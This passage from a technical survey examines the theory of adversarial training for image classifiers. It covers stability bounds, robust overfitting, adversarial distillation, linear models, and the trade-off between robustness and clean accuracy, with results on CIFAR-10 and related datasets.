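$$h(\theta)=\big(|\theta-1|+0.1\,|\theta|\big)^2.$$

Just below $\theta=1$ the prediction is too low, so the worst input is 0.9 and the slope is $-0.18$, while just above $\theta=1$ the worst input is 1.1 and the slope is $0.22$. Two runs, one on each side of this kink, therefore step in opposite directions, cross over and can end up $0.4\alpha$ apart, although they used the same example.

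Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, applied a known bound for losses with kinks. The distance between the two runs is at most of order

$$L\alpha\Big(\sqrt T+\frac Tn\Big).$$

They also constructed a smooth, convex loss for which adversarial training comes close to this limit after at least one pass through the data. Ordinary training on the same loss has only the $T/n$ term.

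Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, objected that this bound does not depend on the radius, although adversarial training turns into ordinary training as the radius goes to zero. They limited the size of the kinks instead. If $L_x$ limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input, the gradient can jump by at most $2L_x\epsilon$. Each step on a shared example then moves the runs apart by at most $2L_x\epsilon\alpha$, which gives

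$$\text{robust generalisation gap}\;\le\;2L\Big(L_x\epsilon+\frac Ln\Big)\alpha T.$$

The first term grows with the radius and with training time but does not shrink with more data. At $\epsilon=0$ it disappears, leaving the bound for ordinary training.

Training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $L=L_x=1$, the term for ordinary training is 0.03 and the extra term at radius 8/255 is 49, so the bound is vacuous for a loss of at most 1. Xing and colleagues' $\sqrt T$ term, which does not depend on the radius, is 2.8 with the same values, and with constants left out. It is smaller than the extra term after about 250 steps, so their bound is tighter in runs of realistic length.

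More data can also help in theory. Xing and colleagues point out that with $n^2$ steps and a learning rate of $n^{-3/2}$, their bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For CIFAR-10 this means 50,000 epochs at a learning rate of about $10^{-7}$, which they call impractical. They instead propose adding a little random noise to the weights and inputs at each step, so that training rarely lands on a kink. They prove that this works for some simple models, including linear and logistic regression.

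### Stability bounds and learning curves

Xiao and colleagues use their bound on the generalisation gap to explain robust overfitting. Longer training lowers the training loss but raises the bound, so past some point further training could increase the test loss. That point comes earlier for a larger radius. Averaging the weights over the run halves the bound, but it still grows with $T$. This is consistent with the finding that weight averaging raises peak robust accuracy without stopping the later decline.

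Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger attack radii on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, as the bound suggests. The experiments used an 18-layer network trained at a constant learning rate of 0.01, with radii from 2/255 to 10/255.

The bound fits training with the usual learning-rate schedule much less well, because it depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With the schedule that Rice and colleagues used, about 95% of that sum comes from the first 100 epochs. Robust overfitting starts only after those epochs, when the rate has dropped and the bound has almost stopped growing. The bound also keeps increasing with the radius, whereas Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting weakens at radii above about 10/255.

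Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, wanted a bound that shrinks with more data. They measure how far the attack's output moves when the weights change. If this sensitivity stays below a fixed limit, their bound on the gap is proportional to $1/n$. But without convexity, the bound also contains the sum of $(2+c)^t$ over all training steps $t$, where $c\ge0$ grows with the sensitivity. After 78,000 steps that sum exceeds $2^{78{,}000}$, so no realistic amount of data makes the bound useful.

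PGD with the sign function has unlimited sensitivity, since a tiny change in a gradient can flip its sign. Tian and Mao replaced the sign with a smooth function, $\tanh(\gamma x)$. With $\gamma=10$, robust overfitting disappeared on CIFAR-10 and the gap narrowed. But the smooth attack was also weaker, and standard PGD could still fool the resulting networks on their own training images. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of a less sensitive attack and an easier training problem. Tian and Mao also tried step rules based on other norms, and nearly all of those closer to the sign rule had gaps of over 30 points.

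Later work looks for more stable algorithms. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) derives bounds suggesting that the gap may be smaller if training updates the perturbations and the weights simultaneously instead of completing the attack first. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the result that adversarial training with SGD is not uniformly stable and develops algorithms that are. But a lack of stability doesn't prove that a gap exists, because two runs can end with very different weights and still classify new images equally well.

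### Signal first, then noise

Feature-learning theories assume a specific kind of data and follow the weights through training to show what the network learns. Stability bounds don't show this because they treat the network as a generic function of its weights.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced one such theory in *Feature Purification* (2020). They argue that ordinary training gives each hidden unit a useful feature plus a small mixture of many others, and that adversarial training removes the mixture. Suppose a unit has weight 1 on its own feature and 0.02 on each of 1,000 others, and a typical input contains ten of those others with random signs. The mixture changes the unit's value by about 0.06. An attacker who spreads a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.5 over all 1,000 can shift it by 0.32 without altering the unit's own feature. According to Xing and colleagues, the theory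 also gives a guarantee for the loss on attacked test data if the attack is weak enough. It therefore explains how adversarial training can succeed, but not why the gap is so large.

Li and Li studied a stronger attack. In the previous section, their memorising classifier showed that a network of moderate size can fit attacked training images without being robust on new ones. They then proved that gradient descent reaches this kind of solution in a simplified setting. Each input consists of several patches of dimension $d$. One patch carries the signal $a\,y\,w^*$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $w^*$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $a$ is the strength of the signal. The other patches contain Gaussian noise orthogonal to $w^*$. The network has two layers and, up to a constant factor, computes

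$$f(x)=\sum_r\sum_j\big(w_r\cdot x[j]\big)^q,$$

where $x[j]$ is patch $j$, the $w_r$ are the weights to be learned and $q$ is an odd number of at least 3. During training the attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$. The radius is so large that just a fraction of about $1/\sqrt d$ of the signal remains. Training minimises a weighted average of the clean and the attacked loss.

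Training then goes through three stages:

1. The weights along $w^*$ grow until the signal is enough to classify clean inputs.
2. These weights almost stop growing. With $d=100$ and $q=3$, the attack leaves about a tenth of the signal, and cubing it leaves a thousandth of its contribution to the output. Attacked examples therefore hardly push the network to learn more of the signal.
3. The attacked training examples still have a high loss, so the network lowers it by fitting their noise patches, which the attack does not change. It eventually recognises every training example by its noise.

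After enough steps, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero with high probability, but robust test error is at least about one half. On a new input, the attack removes most of the signal, and the memorised patterns don't help because the noise is different.

Li and Li observed the three stages in a simulation with 20 training examples. Test accuracy was 98.5% without an attack and 17.5% under PGD, while both training accuracies were 100%. They set the attack radius to 10, equal to the signal's strength, so an attacker can erase the signal from every input and no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy. The simulation therefore illustrates the order of the stages but doesn't show that training missed a robust solution. On real images, they varied the network's size but did not track the stages.

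### When a perfect fit does no harm

In benign overfitting, a model fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data. Earlier papers proved this can happen under adversarial training for linear classifiers and two-layer networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to a simplified transformer with one trained attention layer and a fixed linear output.

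Their data resemble those of Li and Li. An input consists of $M$ patches. The first is one of two orthogonal signals, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$, both of length $\|\mu\|$, and the rest are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$. The attacker may change every patch by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\epsilon$. Three regimes follow, where $d_h$ is the width of the attention layer:

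- If $\epsilon$ is at most of order $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, the attention layer learns to focus on the signal, much as it does without an attack. Robust training and test error both become small if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ exceeds a constant.
- If $\epsilon$ is larger but still below a constant fraction of $\|\mu\|$, the attack cancels the updates to the attention weights. They stay nearly equal for all patches, and the transformer acts like a linear model. Overfitting can still be benign, but training takes $M$ times as many steps, and $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ must exceed a constant divided by the target training loss. For a target of 0.01, that is roughly a hundred times as much.
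- If $\epsilon\ge\|\mu\|$, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two regimes the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. The formula seems to promise robustness for any radius below $\|\mu\|$, but that can't be right. Orthogonal signals of length $\|\mu\|$ are $1.41\,\|\mu\|$ apart, so from $\epsilon=0.71\,\|\mu\|$ an attacker can move both to their midpoint, and no classifier has a robust error below 50%. The unspecified constant in the second regime therefore has to be below 0.71.

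These results are compatible with those of Li and Li, whose attack removes nearly the whole signal. With their radius, $(1-\epsilon/\|\mu\|)^2$ is about $1/d$, which cancels the factor $d$ in the exponent and leaves little or no guarantee. So whether a perfect fit is harmful depends largely on how much of the signal the attack leaves. The data here also have no wrong labels, and Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Hao and Zhang that noise can make overfitting harmful even for linear regression.

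In simulations with up to 22 training examples, the boundary between success and failure followed a constant value of $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. Zhang and colleagues found a similar boundary on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet after adding Gaussian noise to the images to control the SNR. These results show that more data or less noise helps as the theory predicts, but they do not establish which regime unaltered photographs belong to. On the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark, overfitting to attacked images is not benign.

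### Why a very robust teacher can fail

Adversarial distillation trains a student network on attacked images to match the output probabilities of a robust teacher. A more robust teacher often produces a less robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) attributes this to training images that the teacher can classify robustly but the student can't.

Their model has two signal directions, and the student's weights are always orthogonal to one of them. A few training examples carry only this invisible signal. On such an example the student starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for the correct class. The slope of its loss with respect to its margin is

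$$p_{\text{student}}-p_{\text{teacher}}.$$

A confident teacher gives the correct class a probability close to 1, so the slope is about $-0.5$ and training keeps pushing the student to fit the example, which the student can only do by memorising noise. If the teacher instead gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the slope is zero. Ordinary adversarial training has the same effect as a confident teacher because its labels give the correct class a probability of 1.

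Lee and Chung prove that a student with an undecided teacher has almost no robust error on new examples with the visible signal. The robust error on these examples is at least about one half with a confident teacher or ordinary adversarial training, because an attacker can use the memorised noise patterns against any input. Without the invisible examples, ordinary adversarial training also generalises robustly.

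To find such images in CIFAR-10, they trained 60 networks of each architecture with six methods and collected the training images that every network got wrong at its most robust checkpoint. There were 8,979 for a small mobile network, 5,217 for an 18-layer network and 1,559 for a wide 34-layer one, which supports the idea that difficulty depends on the student. They then built training sets in which up to 20% of the images came from this group. Under PGD training and with a confident teacher, robust test accuracy declined more as this share grew, but it stayed stable with an uncertain teacher.

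They also compared two public teachers across five distillation methods. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the teacher's output on the difficult images, which is 0 for complete certainty and 2.3 for equal probabilities over ten classes:

| Teacher's entropy | Student's final AutoAttack accuracy | Fall from peak robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| 1.882 | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

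The confident teacher is a large network trained on 100 million generated images, with 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The two teachers differ in many other ways, but Lee and Chung found the same pattern across a wide range of public networks. Students did better with teachers that were uncertain about the difficult images, and worse with teachers that were more robust. However, an uncertain teacher may give softer labels on all images, which reduces robust overfitting in general, so the experiments that varied the share of difficult images are better evidence for the proposed cause. Those experiments also support the results of Dong, Liu and Shang, who ended robust overfitting by removing the hardest images.

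### Linear models with exact solutions

For linear models on Gaussian data, theorists can calculate the result of adversarial training instead of bounding it. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) does this in the limit where the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ go to infinity with a fixed ratio. The labels come from a linear rule with true weights $w_*$, possibly with noise. Training minimises the worst-case loss plus a penalty on the size of the learned weights $w$.

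In this limit, random variation between training sets disappears, and a small system of equations determines the errors. Without label noise, the clean error is

$$\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{w\cdot w_*}{\|w\|_2\,\|w_*\|_2},$$

so a classifier whose weights are at an angle of 26 degrees to the true ones gets 14% of new inputs wrong. The additional error under attack depends on that angle and on $\epsilon\|w\|_q/\|w\|_2$, the attacker's largest shift in the score relative to the score's typical size. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ ranges from 1, if only one weight is nonzero, to $\sqrt d$, if all have the same size. The penalty affects this ratio and therefore how robust the solution is.

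Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties of the form $\sum_i|w_i|^r$ under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, tuning the strength of each. With no attack, $r=2$ works best because the data are Gaussian. As the attack radius grows, the best $r$ falls smoothly towards 1, the exponent of the attack's dual norm. The $\ell_1$ penalty helps most when data are scarce and the radius is large. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions matched the calculations.

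The choice of norm matters even without an explicit penalty, because the training algorithm has a similar effect. Earlier work showed that, in ordinary training of linear models, gradient descent favours solutions with a small $\ell_2$ norm and other update rules favour other norms. Vilucchio and colleagues cite similar results for adversarial training. Plain gradient descent may therefore favour the wrong norm for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Nobody has established how far this applies to deep networks.

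Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculates the whole course of training under $\ell_2$ attacks when each SGD step uses a new example. As the dimension grows, the robust risk follows a fixed curve given by a system of differential equations.

Linear regression shows what the attack changes. If an example has residual $r$, its worst-case squared error is $(|r|+\epsilon\|w\|_2)^2$. Suppose the residuals are Gaussian with mean zero and variance $R$. Averaging gives

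$$R+2\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt R\,\|w\|_2+\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

The gradient of this expression is the ordinary gradient $\nabla R$ multiplied by $1+\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|w\|_2/\sqrt R$, plus a term that pulls $w$ towards zero. Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary regression with a learning rate and an $\ell_2$ penalty that change during training. Sabelli proves such an equivalence for SGD, up to constant factors, and shows that if training converges, it reaches the solution of ordinary regression with a fixed $\ell_2$ penalty.

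Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust solution, though one does for ordinary regression without label noise. The kinks may explain the difference. In the ordinary case, the gradient on every example is zero at the solution, so the steps shrink as training approaches it. Under attack, individual examples still have nonzero gradients there, and SGD keeps overshooting. Each step uses a new example, so there is no training set to overfit, and these results concern optimisation rather than the robust generalisation gap.

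### Assumptions and confirmed predictions

None of these theories covers the full problem of a deep network trained on photographs with an approximate attack. The feature-learning results use networks with one or two trained layers and data in which signal and noise occupy separate patches. Li and Li, and Lee and Chung, also restrict the training attack to the signal patch. The table lists the main assumptions and the evidence from real images:

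| Theory | Model | Data | Attack during training | Prediction confirmed on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Smooth loss, convex in the weights for the main bound | Any | Exact or approximate | Faster decline at larger radii with a constant learning rate |
| Tian and Mao | Smooth loss | Any | Any, including PGD | Smaller gap with smoother attack steps, though the attack is weaker |
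| Li and Li | Two layers | One signal patch plus noise | Exact, signal patch only | The final pattern of accuracies, but not the three stages |
| Zhang and colleagues | One attention layer | One signal patch plus noise | Exact | Dependence on sample size and added noise |
| Lee and Chung | Two layers, blind to one signal | Two kinds of signal plus noise | Exact, signal patch only | Better students from teachers that are uncertain on difficult images |
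| Vilucchio and colleagues | Linear | Gaussian | Exact | None, simulations only |
| Sabelli | Linear score | Gaussian, each example used once | Exact | None, simulations only |

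## The clean accuracy that robustness costs

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images, by about 8 percentage points for the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers call this the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but they use the phrase for three claims that need different evidence. The first is that today's robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. The second is that learning robustness from a limited number of examples lowers accuracy, so the loss would disappear with enough data. The third and strongest is that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on the data distribution, so no amount of data would help.

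### The cost in published networks

Papers on adversarial training rarely report how accurate a similar network is with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* supplies the missing figures for 186 models on RobustBench. It compares each model with the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard, and almost all of them with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The gaps below are averages in percentage points of clean accuracy:

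| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

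The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, since part of the gap comes from that model's better architecture. The matched gaps are more informative but probably too small. About half of the matches use an ordinary model with a different architecture from the robust one. For example, a popular robust network with 70 layers is compared with an ordinary one that has 40 layers and half the width. The ImageNet baselines come from an older training recipe, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_\infty$ setting had extra training data.

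Training a model to be robust lowers its clean accuracy when only the training method changes. Across published models, however, robustness and clean accuracy tend to improve together, because larger networks and more data help both. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_\infty$ setting average 93.7% clean accuracy, 6 points above the average for the whole list.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, varied only the training radius. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images at 8/255 raised clean accuracy by 5 points but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. On MNIST, training at a radius of 0.1 did not lower clean accuracy.

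### A distribution that forces the cost

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a distribution on which robustness unavoidably lowers clean accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input value $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ values are Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With $d=3{,}072$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.054$, each weak value predicts the label correctly only 52% of the time. Their average is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise cancels. If $p=0.95$, a classifier that uses the average is much more accurate than one that uses $x_1$. But an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with radius $2\eta$, or 0.11, can move the mean of every weak value from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak values then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and their average is right only 0.1% of the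 time.

The theorem covers every classifier. If the clean error is at most $\delta$ and the attacker's radius is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 4% clean error has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

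To see why, take inputs with $x_1=+1$ whose weak values look like class $-1$. Without an attack, these are examples of class $-1$ with a misleading $x_1$, and make up $(1-p)/2$ of the data. Under attack, examples of class $+1$ with a correct $x_1$ look the same, and their share is $p/2$. If the classifier answers $+1$ on a fraction $q$ of such inputs, it makes clean errors on $(1-p)q/2$ of the data and gets $pq/2$ right under attack. It therefore gains $p/(1-p)$ correct answers under attack for each clean error. When $x_1$ and the weak values agree, it gains only $(1-p)/p$. Adding the cases for both values of $x_1$ gives the bound.

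More data can't help here, because the argument applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution. But it holds only if the attacker can completely reverse the weak values and the robust feature is sometimes wrong. If that feature were always right ($p=1$), robustness would not reduce accuracy. The shifted-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs do contain fragile patterns that help predict the label. How accurate a classifier could be without them is still an open question.

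People are the usual evidence that a robust classifier could be very accurate, since small perturbations do not fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

### Classes that lie far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that image data do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust at radius $r$. One such classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an example within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

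The paper measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images with different labels:

| Dataset | Twice the usual radius | Smallest distance between training classes | Smallest distance from a test image to another training class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

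Every distance is more than twice the radius once a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are set aside. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

This conclusion is too strong. The theorem requires every possible image of one class to be separated from every possible image of another, but the measurements cover only the images in the dataset. The paper acknowledges this difference but suggests that close pairs are too rare to matter. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is a counterexample. If we draw 50,000 examples from it using the values above, the nearest two examples of different classes will be about 3.8 apart in $\ell_\infty$ norm, because at least one of the 3,072 noisy values almost always differs a lot. That is over 17 times the required distance of $2\epsilon=0.22$. The sample is therefore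 well separated, yet no classifier for this distribution is both 99% accurate and robust.

If the differently labelled images in a sample are well separated, some function fits that sample robustly. Shuffling the labels wouldn't change this, provided that no two images were nearly identical. The classifier in the proof also needs the distance from its input to every possible cat or lorry, which a learner with 50,000 images doesn't know.

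### Bounds from optimal transport

Optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost, gives an exact limit on robust accuracy. Consider two equally common classes, and pair up their examples. If two paired examples are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, an attacker can move both to the same point, and no classifier gets both right. The lowest possible robust error is therefore half of the largest share of examples that can be paired in this way:

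$$\min_f R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\tfrac12\,\sup\,\Pr\big[\|x-x'\|_p\le2\epsilon\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from the two classes and the supremum is over all ways of pairing them.

In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, shifting the weak features of one class by $2\eta$ makes them match those of the other class. Examples from the two classes can then be paired if they have the same $x_1$, which is possible for 10% of examples when $p=0.95$. A classifier must get at least one example in each pair wrong, so the lowest possible robust error is 5%, which using $x_1$ alone achieves.

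*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that two groups, one of them Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), estimated such bounds on standard image datasets and found a minimum error of zero at typical radii. This follows from the separation of the images, so it adds little independent evidence. The sample of 50,000 examples above would also give an estimate of zero, although the true value is 5%. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that Bhagoji and colleagues did not establish how the value for a dataset relates to the value for the underlying distribution.

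### What limited data costs

Even if an accurate robust classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it from the available data. The errors of trained networks suggest this. "A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images, while an ordinary network reached 100% and 93.8%. Adversarial training hardly reduced the fit to clean training images, so nearly all the lost accuracy was a failure to generalise. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap in clean accuracy between the TRADES network and the ordinary one narrowed from 4 points to 2.6 when both used dropout.

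Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how extra training points can raise the clean error even when every label is correct. They study linear regression without noise, where the learner chooses the weights with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm among all those that fit the training data exactly.

Suppose the true weights are $(1,0,1)$ and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$. The smallest weights that fit this example are $(0,0,1)$, which are wrong only in the first weight. If the first input value has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error is 1. Suppose we then add the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct label, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight is now wrong by ½ and multiplies a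 value that varies much more, so the expected squared error rises to $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot10=2.75$.

A third, independent example would determine all the weights and remove the problem. Extra points also do no harm if all input values are uncorrelated and have the same variance, because the norm that the learner minimises then matches the test error. So the loss of accuracy comes from having too few examples and using the wrong norm to choose among the solutions that fit them.

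If adversarial training works the same way, the drop in clean accuracy should shrink as the dataset grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues saw nearly the opposite, because adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when they had few training examples, especially on MNIST, and the drop appeared only as they added more. Both results could come from one curve. In the Gaussian model of Chen and colleagues, with a weak attacker, the difference in clean loss first widens and then shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Nobody has traced the whole curve on images, however, so this explanation is a guess.

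Robust self-training supplies the missing data without new labels. An ordinary network labels extra images, and a second network then trains adversarially on the original and the newly labelled images. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of this method has no clean cost, and that its robust error equals its clean error. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and one architecture:

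| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 7.9, compared with ordinary training on the same data. Wu and colleagues' transformer, trained with generated images, later reached 95.8% clean accuracy. Much of the original loss was therefore avoidable. These results don't show whether the rest is too, because the best ordinary models reach 99.5% and no robust network comes close.

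The loss of clean accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker can make. In the same study, robust training against rotations and shifts, instead of small pixel changes, raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### The argument from high dimension

A separate line of theory holds that in high dimensions, adversarial examples are unavoidable for every classifier that makes some errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one class on each, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier can separate them perfectly by measuring the length of the input. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors in 20 million test points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18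 from its starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The cause is the concentration of measure, which means that in high dimension almost all of a space lies close to any set that isn't tiny. On a sphere in $n$ dimensions, a typical coordinate has size only $1/\sqrt n$, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. The set of errors that stays furthest from other points is a cap around a pole. Even a cap containing 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator. For an error rate $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

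$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

In 500 dimensions, this gives a distance of 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. Doubling that distance requires reducing the error rate to about 2 in a million.

On the spheres, a model can become much more robust only by reducing its clean error, so accuracy and robustness do not trade off there.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images with values between 0 and 1. Let $U_c$ be the highest density of class $c$ relative to a uniform spread over all possible images. If a classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to class $c$, then a random image from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$ with probability at least

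$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

At $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound is 93% for a class spread evenly over all possible images, where $U_c=1$. But almost all such images look like random noise, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space. If every image in a class used only the same half of the brightness range in four of its 3,072 values, $U_c$ would be at least 16 and the bound would fall below zero. The formula is the same for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but at 8/255 the fraction is about 5, so the bound is vacuous for every class.

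Shafahi and colleagues also show that higher dimension alone does not make classifiers easier to fool. If every MNIST pixel becomes a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels, the dimension quadruples, and the $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to fool every classifier doubles along with the image's $\ell_2$ norm. They suggest that the complexity of the images matters instead. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers for enlarged MNIST images of almost the same dimension. They suspect that adversarially trained classifiers were already near the fundamental limit on robustness.

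### Measuring concentration on images

Researchers can test that suspicion by looking for a set of errors that few inputs lie near. For a clean error rate $\alpha$, let $h(\alpha,\epsilon)$ be the smallest share of inputs that lie within $\epsilon$ of a set containing at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. Every classifier with clean error $\alpha$ has a robust error of at least $h(\alpha,\epsilon)$. If $h$ is large, concentration makes robustness impossible. Finding one such set with few inputs nearby is enough to show that $h$ is small.

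Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for MNIST by cutting off 1% of the images along the direction in which the data vary most. The average $\ell_2$ distance from an image to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a similar error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3.

Mahloujifar and colleagues made the search systematic. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they searched only sets bounded by boxes, which are simple enough that a result on a sample carries over to the distribution. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best set gave a robust error of 18.1%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched sets bounded by flat surfaces and lowered this to 6.3% for the same clean error. Today's best networks have a robust error of about 25%, so concentration explains little of it. The survey *It Is All About Data*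 (2023) also describes a gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 between the robustness that concentration permits and what trained models achieve. Zhao considers the sphere bound alone unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

These measurements don't prove that a classifier can achieve 6.3% robust error, because they assume it is right everywhere outside the chosen set, which may be impossible to learn. They also ignore the labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that this misstates the realistic limit, because a set chosen only for being hard to reach need not contain the images that classifiers get wrong. The concentration argument is therefore much weaker for images, but another kind of limit could still exist.

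### Mixing robust and ordinary classifiers

One way to lower the cost without new data is to combine two networks. Let $g(x)$ be the class probabilities from an ordinary network and $h(x)$ those from a robust one. A mixed classifier uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x).$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, a fully confident ordinary network can override the robust one only if the robust network's top class leads by less than 0.25. This helps on clean images, because the ordinary network is usually right when the robust one's lead is small. Under attack, the ordinary network may be confidently wrong, so the mixture is guaranteed to be correct only where the robust network is correct by a margin of more than 0.25. Mixing therefore works best if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack.

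MixedNUTS (Bai and colleagues, 2024) strengthens this difference by transforming the robust network's scores before mixing, with no further training. In *VanillaBench*, its clean accuracy of 95.2% is the highest of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_\infty$ setting, but 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model. A limit like that of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier, including a mixture. A mixture also has to run two networks.

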